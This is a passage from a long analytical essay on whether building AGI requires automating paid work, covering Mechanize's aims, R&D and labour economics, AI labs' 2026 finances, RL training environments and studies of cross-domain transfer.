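They attribute a stronger version to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and they count three of these as research, in biology, neuroscience and economics. They found no place where he clearly argues that rapid growth would come from using AI throughout the economy.

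Both essays are from before 2026, but the emphasis on research has lasted. The Decoder reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had made faster, more automated scientific research part of their plans. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist until that month, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which will start by automating large machine-learning experiments and later move into other sciences. These developers want to automate work, but they emphasise research. Replacing paid workers isn't always their reason for spending on data centres, either. A DeepMind executive described the industry's unprecedented capital spending as a bet on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, according to the headline of The Information's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*.

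Public statements are weak evidence of what companies will do. A chief executive has good reason to talk about curing cancer rather than replacing accountants, and all three laboratories sell AI for ordinary work. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'* praised Mechanize for being straightforward but disagreed with it, and quoted the journalist Kevin Roose as saying that tech executives once "had the decency to lie about it". Still, if the laboratories mean what they say, developers can work towards AGI for reasons other than Mechanize's, even when they buy the same training tasks.

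### Is broad automation worth more than automated research?

Unlike the leaders of these laboratories, Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary jobs, both before and after AI can do research as well as people can. Their argument starts with how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to economic growth.

US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, R&D funded by private firms contributed around 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett infer from a separate study of public research that government-funded R&D contributed about as much. Together they account for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from capital, because each worker had more equipment to use. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of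 known methods.

Erdil and Barnett then compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when the economy gets more of one input. In the US the elasticity of output with respect to labour is around 0.6, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. They put the figure for R&D at about a fifth of that, so 1% more R&D would raise output by around 0.12%. The country also spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour. They advise automating the work that currently accounts for the most spending on wages, which is ordinary work.

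These figures could understate the importance of research, so Erdil and Barnett also try an assumption they consider too generous, that R&D explains all productivity growth beyond what extra capital and labour can account for. The elasticity for R&D then rises to about 0.3, still only half the figure for labour.

They also argue that research will be hard to automate. A US occupational survey lists 14 main tasks for medical scientists, and Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. If AI must master all of this before it can replace a scientist, it will probably first become able to do many jobs that are more routine. Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up progress dramatically,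 since experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

Critics of the essay doubted that the past was a good guide. Human researchers need decades of education, can work only so many hours a day and keep only a few things in mind at once. AI researchers might have none of these limits, and automated research could then contribute far more than human research did. The elasticities describe modest changes in an economy run by people, and replacing every scientist with thousands of tireless AI copies would be a much larger change. But the same doubt applies to the figure for labour, since nobody has observed an economy in which machines do all the work.

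Other critics disputed the order in which AI would take over jobs. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would save a lot of money. Their work is lightly regulated, and unlike surgeons, they can fail often, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. AI companies also understand this job better than any other and own years of records of how their staff did it. These are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. The example of medical scientists does little to weaken them, because AI research doesn't involve handling tissue samples.

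Measuring value by output also drew an objection. A cure for cancer could be worth much more to people than it adds to national income. Governments might prioritize chip and weapons research for the sake of power, even if automating shops and offices would produce more growth.

Barnett replied that he and Erdil had claimed that automating R&D alone would raise output by much less than automating labour in general, not that technological progress was unimportant. Progress also depends on people and equipment outside the laboratory to build the infrastructure for experiments, make the instruments and put the results to use. Asked about superintelligence, Barnett said he expected AI to match or surpass people at virtually everything in the long run, but did not see how that refuted the claim.

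The reply clears up a misunderstanding, but it leaves the value of a cure out of the comparison and does not show that automated research would have the same modest effect as human research. Even so, the essay makes a reasonable case that a company seeking revenue should start with ordinary work, partly because most of the benefit of research goes to people who don't pay for it. Although a firm may see this as a reason to avoid research, a government or charity might see it as a reason to fund it.

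The argument is therefore about which uses of AI would make the most money. Advertising may be the most profitable use of a search engine, but a developer can build one without wanting to sell advertisements. Similarly, a developer could build AGI for other uses even if ordinary jobs accounted for nearly all of AI's economic value.

### Is it a good goal?

Mechanize's announcement angered people who worry about AI safety, partly because of where its founders had worked. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*). Another critic saw the move as almost confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more powerful AI.

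In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders' decision made sense given their beliefs that AGI is relatively far off, that its problems will be easy to solve, and that faster development won't make them harder. He thinks those beliefs are wrong. He also objects to some of the outcomes the founders accept, so they would still disagree about values even if they agreed on the forecasts.

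The founders object to calls for delay on the grounds that delay has victims too. If automation would lead to cures for fatal diseases, people will die while they wait for it. This is a serious point, but it assumes that faster automation would arrive safely. The claim that automation is inevitable isn't a good reason to reject delay either, because people would still want time to prepare.

The more common objection is that people will lose their jobs. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise, because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". That might happen while AI can do only some kinds of work. But Mechanize aims to automate all valuable work, and success would leave no such roles. Even if people kept the jobs that were too expensive to automate, wages could shrink to almost nothing as a share of income, as they do in Restrepo's model.

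Besiroglu's second answer was that people also receive income from sources other than wages, including rents, dividends and government welfare. The Decoder reports that the founders support ideas such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but have no concrete plan for the transition. Barnett argues that the goal is justified if society as a whole becomes richer, because the gain would outweigh the harm from lost jobs.

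Whether it would do so for the people who lose those jobs depends on who gets the gain. Imagine a town of 100 people who each earn $50,000 a year, for a total of $5 million. Machines take over all the work and triple the town's income to $15 million, but five people own the machines. The other 95 have nothing unless the owners share or the government makes them. A tax of a third on the owners' income would raise $5 million, which would more than cover the old wages of all 95. Barnett is right that a richer society could compensate everyone, but somebody would have to make that happen.

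Workers have bargaining power because their employers need them and they can strike. A government that depends on taxes from wages also has a reason to keep people in work. Full automation would weaken both kinds of pressure just when most people came to depend on payments from the state. Besiroglu's list of other incomes does not deal with this problem, because people without property would rely on welfare and could not defend it by threatening to stop working.

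## Does the cost of building AGI oblige developers to sell automation?

A laboratory might have no wish to automate the economy and still have to do it, if replacing workers were the only way to pay for AGI. The argument has four steps:

1. Building AGI takes an enormous amount of computing power.
2. Nobody will pay for that much computing power without revenue, or a believable promise of revenue.
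3. Only the money that employers now spend on wages is large enough to provide it.
4. A developer who wants AGI must therefore aim to automate the economy.

### What AI development costs

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent about $9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, and at most 27% to serving customers. Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

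Anthropic's bill for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than in the same period of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That implies nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the previous two quarters together. OpenAI filed for its own share sale confidentially, so outsiders know less about its finances. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026, roughly double its 2025 spending.

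Anthropic has promised to spend far more, about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the equipment is running. Anthropic could avoid some of this spending, because from early 2027 it can give 90 days' notice to end a contract worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a rival developer.

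The owners of the biggest data centres spend more still. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own guidance for capital spending in 2026 and gets $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Adding this total to Anthropic's commitments would count some equipment twice, because Anthropic rents from three of the four. The total also includes spending that isn't for AI. More than a quarter of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business.

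These sums are the cost of developing today's models and running them for customers. Nobody knows what AGI would cost, and a different method might be much cheaper. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* lists several new laboratories that believe progress now depends on fundamentally new approaches, including Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. If one of them found a method that needed a hundredth of the computing power, the funding argument would fail because AGI would no longer be so expensive. But a new method could also need just as much computing power, and anyone who expects AGI to come from current methods has good reason to expect it to be expensive.

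### Who pays for it?

Anthropic's investors paid for its research long before its customers did. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports 2024 revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion. In 2025 revenue rose to $4.59 billion and the operating loss to $8.06 billion.

Investors have since supplied much more than Anthropic has used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders.

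The reserves and the new money total around $210 billion. Without any revenue from customers, that would pay for computing for a little over five years at the third quarter's rate, but only two years at $103 billion a year. Investors' money can therefore replace customer revenue for a long time, but not indefinitely on the scale that Anthropic is planning.

Anthropic's customers now cover most of its costs. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion and its operating loss $567 million, Rijo reports. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power under expensive short-term contracts and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months has little to do with the cost of AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first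 half was an accounting charge, which arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and their value rose with the company's.

The four large technology companies have mostly funded their investments with income from their existing businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion and their operations brought in $498 billion in cash, according to a Turkish financial site's report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Much of that cash came from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud computing, which existed long before anyone could sell an AI worker.

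But this source is nearly used up. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value the day after they announced their results. They can no longer rely on their profits alone and have to persuade investors that the spending will pay off.

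It is unclear whether a laboratory with nothing to sell could raise enough money to build AGI. Matching OpenAI's projected 2026 research computing for five years would cost about $95 billion. Anthropic has raised more than that, but its investors could see its revenue growing about tenfold every year, so its fundraising doesn't show that they would give as much to a laboratory with no product. Donors and Microsoft supported OpenAI before ChatGPT existed, but they weren't paying for research on today's scale.

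A government could afford to fund AGI development. The $19 billion projected for OpenAI is about 0.1% of total pay in the US, and $103 billion a year is only about 0.6%. Congress could raise that money through taxes and give it to a public laboratory that sold nothing. Voters might refuse, and a public laboratory might be slow or badly run. Still, the money exists, so the claim that AGI needs revenue applies at most to private developers.

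### Is only the wage bill large enough?

The midpoint of the four companies' spending guidance for 2026 is $730 billion, about 4% of the $18 trillion that American workers earn in a year. This does not by itself mean that AI must replace 4% of American labour for the spending to break even.

The calculation goes wrong in two ways. First, what the companies buy lasts longer than a year. Google expects its servers and networking equipment, which account for about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure, to last six years. The other 35% goes to data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies divide their spending like this and the average data centre lasts 20 years, a year's use of everything they buy in 2026 costs about $92 billion.

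Second, a seller collects only part of the wages its customers save, or they would have no reason to switch. If it charges a fifth of those wages, as in the earlier example of Mechanize's market, it must replace $460 billion of wages to collect $92 billion.

The companies will also keep buying equipment. If they spent at the 2026 rate for six years, they would then be using six years' worth of equipment at once, at a cost of about $550 billion a year.

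| Cost to recover | Amount | Share of US pay | Share of US pay to replace if the seller charges a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital spending in 2026, in a single year | $730 billion | 4.1% | 20% |
| One year's use of the equipment from 2026 | $92 billion | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| One year's use after six years of such spending | $550 billion | 3.1% | 15% |
| One year of Anthropic's five largest computing deals | $103 billion | 0.6% | 2.9% |

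The true requirement could be higher, because the table leaves out electricity, staff, interest and profit. Spending might also keep rising, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027. But the table is based on the assumption that every dollar must come from replacing American workers. Developers can also sell products that don't replace anyone, and they sell worldwide. Total pay worldwide is around $60 trillion, so the $550 billion would be less than 5% of it.

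Advertising shows that an industry can earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without replacing its customers' workers. Google's search and related business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, or about $250 billion a year at that rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. Anthropic couldn't collect another $250 billion from advertisers, though, because their budgets are limited. Google is also finding that people who read an AI-written answer click on fewer links.

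Cloud computing is another large market. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, and Google's took in $30.7 billion. But some of this revenue came from AI developers such as Anthropic, so part of it is investors' money passing from one company to another.

Even if wages were the only source of revenue, a developer that needed to replace 3% or even 15% of American labour would have no financial need to automate all of it.

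### What do customers pay for?

Anthropic earns its money mainly from subscriptions and use of its models, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence". Customers use Claude for coding, research, analysis and other complex work. More than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September.

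These sales do not measure how many workers Claude has replaced. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on Claude might have dismissed a programmer, or it might have kept all its programmers and had them write twice as much software. Anthropic receives the same payment in both cases.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, discuss OpenAI's research on more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts finished their tasks faster and more cheaply with AI. Kourabi and Patel expect AI mostly to assist consultants and software engineers in the near term, and think it is more likely to replace people in short, repetitive work, such as call-centre jobs. This is a forecast, but a developer could make a lot of money from both assisting workers and replacing them.

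It is harder to establish whether customers profit from their spending. Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. They presumably think the product has some use. But a company can spend heavily before it gains anything, either to experiment or because it fears its competitors. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have cut back because of the cost.

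Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by 47% in the third. It is locked into most of its large computing contracts, while many of its customers can leave at any time. If growth slows further, the company will be under pressure to sell whatever employers will pay for, and automation that replaces staff may be the easiest product to sell. This pressure comes from the contracts Anthropic chose to sign. A developer that had committed to buying less computing could be more selective about what it sells.

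### How the need for revenue steers research

Money influences which tasks laboratories train models on. One founder of a company that makes RL environments told Barber and Denain that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work fits both descriptions perfectly. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so $1 billion spent only on tasks would buy 500,000 to 5 million of them.

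Laboratories spend much less on training tasks than on computing power, but the tasks they buy help determine how they use that power. Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A laboratory that buys a bookkeeping task for $500 is therefore also choosing to spend several times that amount on training a model to do bookkeeping.

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that now sell environments. OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, often for about $20,000 each. Anthropic is often a new supplier's first customer, and Kourabi and Patel think it wants many suppliers so that they compete on price. An active market also attracts investors, who can cover some of the suppliers' costs. This makes simulated office work cheaper for the laboratories, and unsubsidised research looks more expensive by comparison.

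Investors are still funding simulated environments. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, which pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations, raised $16 million in October. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, was among the investors. Patronus AI raised $50 million in June to test agents in simulated settings, and micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments.

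Jerry Tworek resigned from OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years, saying that the fundamental research he wanted to do was no longer possible there. His new company, Core Automation, is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. Tworek has not rejected automation, since the company also wants to become "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research.

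His departure is suggestive, but The Decoder does not blame investors in its short account. A large laboratory might also avoid fundamental research because its current methods are working, or because a new idea needs computing power that other teams want.

Anthropic's use of its computing power is some evidence that commercial pressure has limits. Anthropic said in its filing that customers had consistently wanted more computing power than it could supply, yet it devoted about two-thirds of its computing power to research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026. It could presumably have earned more that year by selling more of it to customers.

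The example is weaker than it looks, because research can be an investment in later sales. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who accept this plan are paying for automated research because they expect it to make money eventually, and they don't have to insist that every project replace office workers.

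Anthropic's legal structure also gives it some protection from shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Forrester nevertheless expects the share sale to force Anthropic to choose between pursuing its plans for innovation, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results that satisfy public investors.

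On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders had little reason to object that day, because the shares had just risen enough to value the company at around $2 trillion. The promise will be harder to keep if a delay threatens the revenue Anthropic needs to pay for its computing contracts.

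## Does training on work tasks, one after another, produce general ability?

AI labs buy simulated office work to train models on, partly because customers will pay for the skills the models learn. The labs may also hope that this training will make models general. A model that has practised enough kinds of work might be able to do work it has never practised, and eventually anything else a person can do. If no other training could achieve this, every developer who wanted AGI would have to train models on work that people are paid to do, even developers who did not want to automate that work.

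### How a job becomes training

Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI labs, has published an unusually detailed account of how it turned customer support into a training exercise (*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*; Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026).

The simulated employer is an online shop for computer parts. It has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and warranty policies, and the model has 23 tools for searching and changing them. Each attempt at a task gets its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one attempt doesn't affect the others.

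The tasks must be ones that models often get wrong. In one, a shop's customer-support agent must find every order for a certain product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results at a time, and GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November. It reported these as the full list instead of asking for more. The best model Surge tested in early 2026 passed 30.8% of the shop's tasks.

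For each task, experts write a list of grading criteria, such as whether the answer points out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. Another AI model then checks the answer against the list. In training, the score is the share of criteria met, so an answer that meets six of eight earns 0.75. In a test, an answer passes only if it meets all eight.

The model attempts each task 16 times. Surge used a version of a common RL method, group relative policy optimisation, which compares the attempts with one another:

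$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of one attempt, *A*ᵢ is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of all attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the best attempt has an advantage of about 1.4, the worst about −1.4 and the other two 0. Training then favours the steps of the best attempt over those of the worst.

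Surge trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on a single pass through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 tasks not used in training rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, so it still failed nearly two-thirds of them.

Mehta and colleagues don't give the cost. At the usual $200 to $2,000 each, 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Computing at Mechanize's rate of $2,400 per task would add $2.4 million, though a single pass through the tasks may have cost much less. The simulated setting costs extra. One person told Barber and Denain that a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging program, costs around $300,000. A laboratory that wanted exclusive use of an environment would pay four or five times the normal price.

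### Which work do developers choose?

Developers look for work that is valuable to customers and easy to grade. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who invested in Mechanize, adds a third condition he calls "grindability", meaning that a model can attempt the same task many times in parallel from the same starting point.

Patel uses this to explain why AI has improved faster at coding than at computer use (operating websites and programs as a person would). Success is easy to check in both, whether the task is to write a program that passes its tests or to order the right item for a customer. But a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, whereas Amazon would soon notice a thousand agents trying its checkout and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has already sued the AI company Perplexity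 over a shopping agent.

Developers can train on copies of websites instead, but good copies take a lot of work. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copies on sale are too buggy to be useful. Patel mentions other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good examples in pretraining. He expects better coding agents to start building the copies, so computer use may catch up.

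He is less hopeful about building a business, winning court cases or getting a candidate elected. An election campaign can last a year and produces one result. Nobody can rerun it 15 times with different slogans to find out which decisions won it, so the comparison in the formula above is impossible. A simulation would need voters who react as real voters do.

Public tests of AI agents show that developers' attention is uneven. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched examples from 43 collections of tasks to US occupations. The examples were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. By the team's estimate, 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but only 1.4% of the examples involved management and 0.3% involved law.

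Management and law have large wage bills, but these have not been enough to attract developers. Wang and colleagues think convenience matters more, particularly clear instructions and results that are easy to verify. They studied tests, and the private tasks that laboratories train on may be more varied. But if those tasks follow the same pattern, models are practising a small and unusual part of paid work, and would have to become general without much practice at persuading, negotiating or deciding what is worth doing.

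### Does training data decide how general a model is?

Mechanize's founders think better practice tasks would solve this problem. They argue in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) that AI developers have repeatedly underestimated the importance of training data. Their main example compares DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned by predicting text. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training but could only play Go, whereas GPT-3 could write essays, translate and write code. The founders attribute the difference mainly to what each system trained on.

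The founders fear that laboratories will repeat DeepMind's mistake by spending ever more computing power on narrow exercises. They say that training on problems with checkable answers may produce models that can prove theorems and solve hard puzzles but can't cope with open-ended work. An infrastructure engineer, for instance, has to keep a system secure and running when parts of it fail, and code that passes a few simple tests may not meet either requirement. The founders want specialists to spend months building environments that cover whole jobs. By "sweatshop data" they mean the cheap labelling work that earlier AI systems relied on.

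The comparison with GPT-3 is a good argument for varied training data, but not for practice at paid work. GPT-3's breadth came from the variety of the text it learned to predict, much of which people had written for reasons other than work, and nobody trained it to do a job. To repeat that success, someone would look for the most varied training available, and invoices and support tickets are not obviously more varied than games, science and conversation.

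The two systems also had different designs and objectives. AlphaGo Zero could only choose moves on a Go board, so it couldn't have written an essay whatever it had trained on. We can't tell from this one pair how much of the difference in ability came from the data.

The founders' argument is more convincing for long tasks. GPT-3 could write a paragraph about almost anything, but it could not have managed a software project for a month. Text usually records the finished result of such a project and leaves out most of the mistakes and corrections, so practice with feedback might teach a model things that predicting text does not. But long computer games and mathematical research problems also require planning and recovering from mistakes, so this practice doesn't have to come from jobs.

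Besiroglu and colleagues say developers must build realistic simulations only until AI can learn by trial and error in the real world, as people do. If AI gained that ability soon, the simulations would matter much less.

### Patel's dilemma

This possibility is a problem for anyone who believes both that AGI is close and that laboratories should be buying thousands of simulated office tasks. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in teaching them Excel in advance, and that if they won't, AGI is not close, because they lack an ability it needs.

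Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, because other laboratories prepare their slides differently and the biologist will have other small judgements to make tomorrow. A new lab assistant could learn to make each one from a few words of advice, but building a training set for every one would be impractical.

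He also quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who compares current training with expert systems. Engineers built these programs, which were popular in the 1980s, by questioning specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. Today companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and demonstrate their reasoning, and then train models to imitate it. Millidge argues that if models need so much specially prepared help, they must still lack "the critical core of learning" that AGI requires. He moved his forecast of AGI only slightly later as a result.

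The comparison with expert systems is only partly right, because a neural network that practises one subject sometimes improves at another. Adding rules about tax law to a medical expert system would not have improved its diagnoses. In RL, a model can also find methods that no expert demonstrated. If practice in a few hundred areas improved performance in most others, the experts' work would be a way of producing general ability rather than a sign that it was missing.

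Teaching jobs one at a time might also be affordable. Wang and colleagues count 743 occupations in the US government's occupational database that involve using a computer. Buying 1,000 tasks for each occupation, at $2,000 per task, would cost a laboratory about $1.5 billion, and computing at Mechanize's rate would add $1.8 billion. The total is far less than the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. But 1,000 tasks were not nearly enough to make Surge's model a reliable support agent, and many jobs would be much harder to simulate. The laboratory would also have to pay again whenever the jobs changed.

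A system trained on one work task after another might do most paid work and so meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. It would do badly under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, because it would need a new training set for each skill.

### Can laboratories escape the dilemma?

Teaching a model skills in advance can make sense even if it could learn them at work, because every copy then starts with those skills, while people each have to learn accounting software for themselves. If a laboratory spends $4 million on this training and ten million people use the model, the cost is 40 cents per user. Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as web browsers, but replies that most jobs also depend on knowledge of a specific company, which a shared training run can't teach. The saving is a good reason to teach Excel in advance, but it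 doesn't show that AGI is close.

Patel also infers what laboratories really expect from the tasks they choose. If they thought they were about to automate AI research, he says, they wouldn't need to teach models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. But laboratories have customers who will pay for slides, so a company could expect AGI in two years and still train models to make them for the revenue.

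A model might also learn on the job without any change to its weights, by using its context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier steps it takes into account while working. New employees often need six months to become productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might learn as much about the company as they do.

Patel raises this possibility in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* but doubts that it will be enough. Models process information in small pieces called tokens, and an hour of video takes about a million of them. In Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, each token in the context takes 320 kilobytes of memory, so an hour of video would need about 320 gigabytes. Newer designs use less. Even with enough memory, the model would lose whatever it learned when the session ended, unless developers found a way to transfer it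 to the weights.

Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei that models can do worse in long contexts if trained on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not fully prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

Laboratories could also answer that they teach Excel as a means to general ability. In Patel's account, they are betting that millions of tasks in thousands of environments will teach models how to approach any unfamiliar problem, including how to recover from errors and make progress when instructions are ambiguous. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that the variety of environments matters more than the number of tasks. A thousand exercises in one spreadsheet program could make a model very good at that program, but the model would need to work in programs with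 different rules to learn to adapt.

Patel has since accepted part of this answer. He now credits RL with producing agents competent enough to start gaining real experience. If so, training them in advance was not pointless, because they could not have begun learning on the job without it. He also expects on-the-job learning to arrive gradually, with human-level performance perhaps five to ten years after his December essay, so a laboratory could reasonably teach office skills in the meantime. The dilemma is a stronger objection to people who expect current training to produce AGI within a year or two.

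Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether training on varied tasks will produce general ability. Researchers have begun to study this on a small scale.

### Does practice in one domain improve others?

In the usual experiment, researchers train a model with RL on one kind of task and compare its scores on other kinds before and after. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model, which they trained only on mathematics.

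The model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its scores also rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions. On four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Huan and colleagues also trained the same model to imitate a larger model's solutions. This raised its mathematics score to 49.8%, but its average on those four tests fell to 21.1%.

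Some of the improvement from RL may be superficial. The starting model came straight from pretraining, and such models often fail to answer in the form a test requires. After the model practised mathematics, its score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. It probably didn't learn much about planning from mathematics, and may mostly have learned to answer in the required form.

Other experiments have found less general improvement. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning gained 1.7 percentage points in that subject after 100 steps and lost 0.3 points on other tasks. The gap widened with further training.

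One possible explanation is that RL transfers best to subjects a model has already learned in pretraining. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 billion and 32 billion weights, each time on 3,000 examples from one of six domains. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even when the model was trained on a different domain. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program would do, and questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training in the same domain.

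The first three subjects are common in pretraining data and the other three are rarer, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that RL brings out existing knowledge in the common subjects and teaches new skills in the rarer ones. This counts against the hope that training a model on a few jobs will also teach it the others. Reading tables is an ordinary part of office work, and the model needed separate practice at it. But the finding also suggests that much of a model's breadth comes from pretraining, which is not practice at paid work.

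In a larger experiment, the result also depended on the model. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues then compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The team theorizes that RL mainly changes how often a model chooses methods it already has.

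Suppose a model solves half its problems with algebra and half by checking every possible case. If algebra earns higher scores in training, the model might end up using it 90% of the time. It would then do better on unfamiliar problems that suit algebra and worse on a scheduling puzzle that can only be solved case by case. Training on office work could have the same effect, since the habits of a good support agent would help in some other jobs and hinder in others.

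The mathematical version of the theory assumes a fixed set of methods, so it cannot rule out that longer or more varied training would produce new ones. But it does suggest why experiments that look similar have had such different results.

### What happens when agents change environments?

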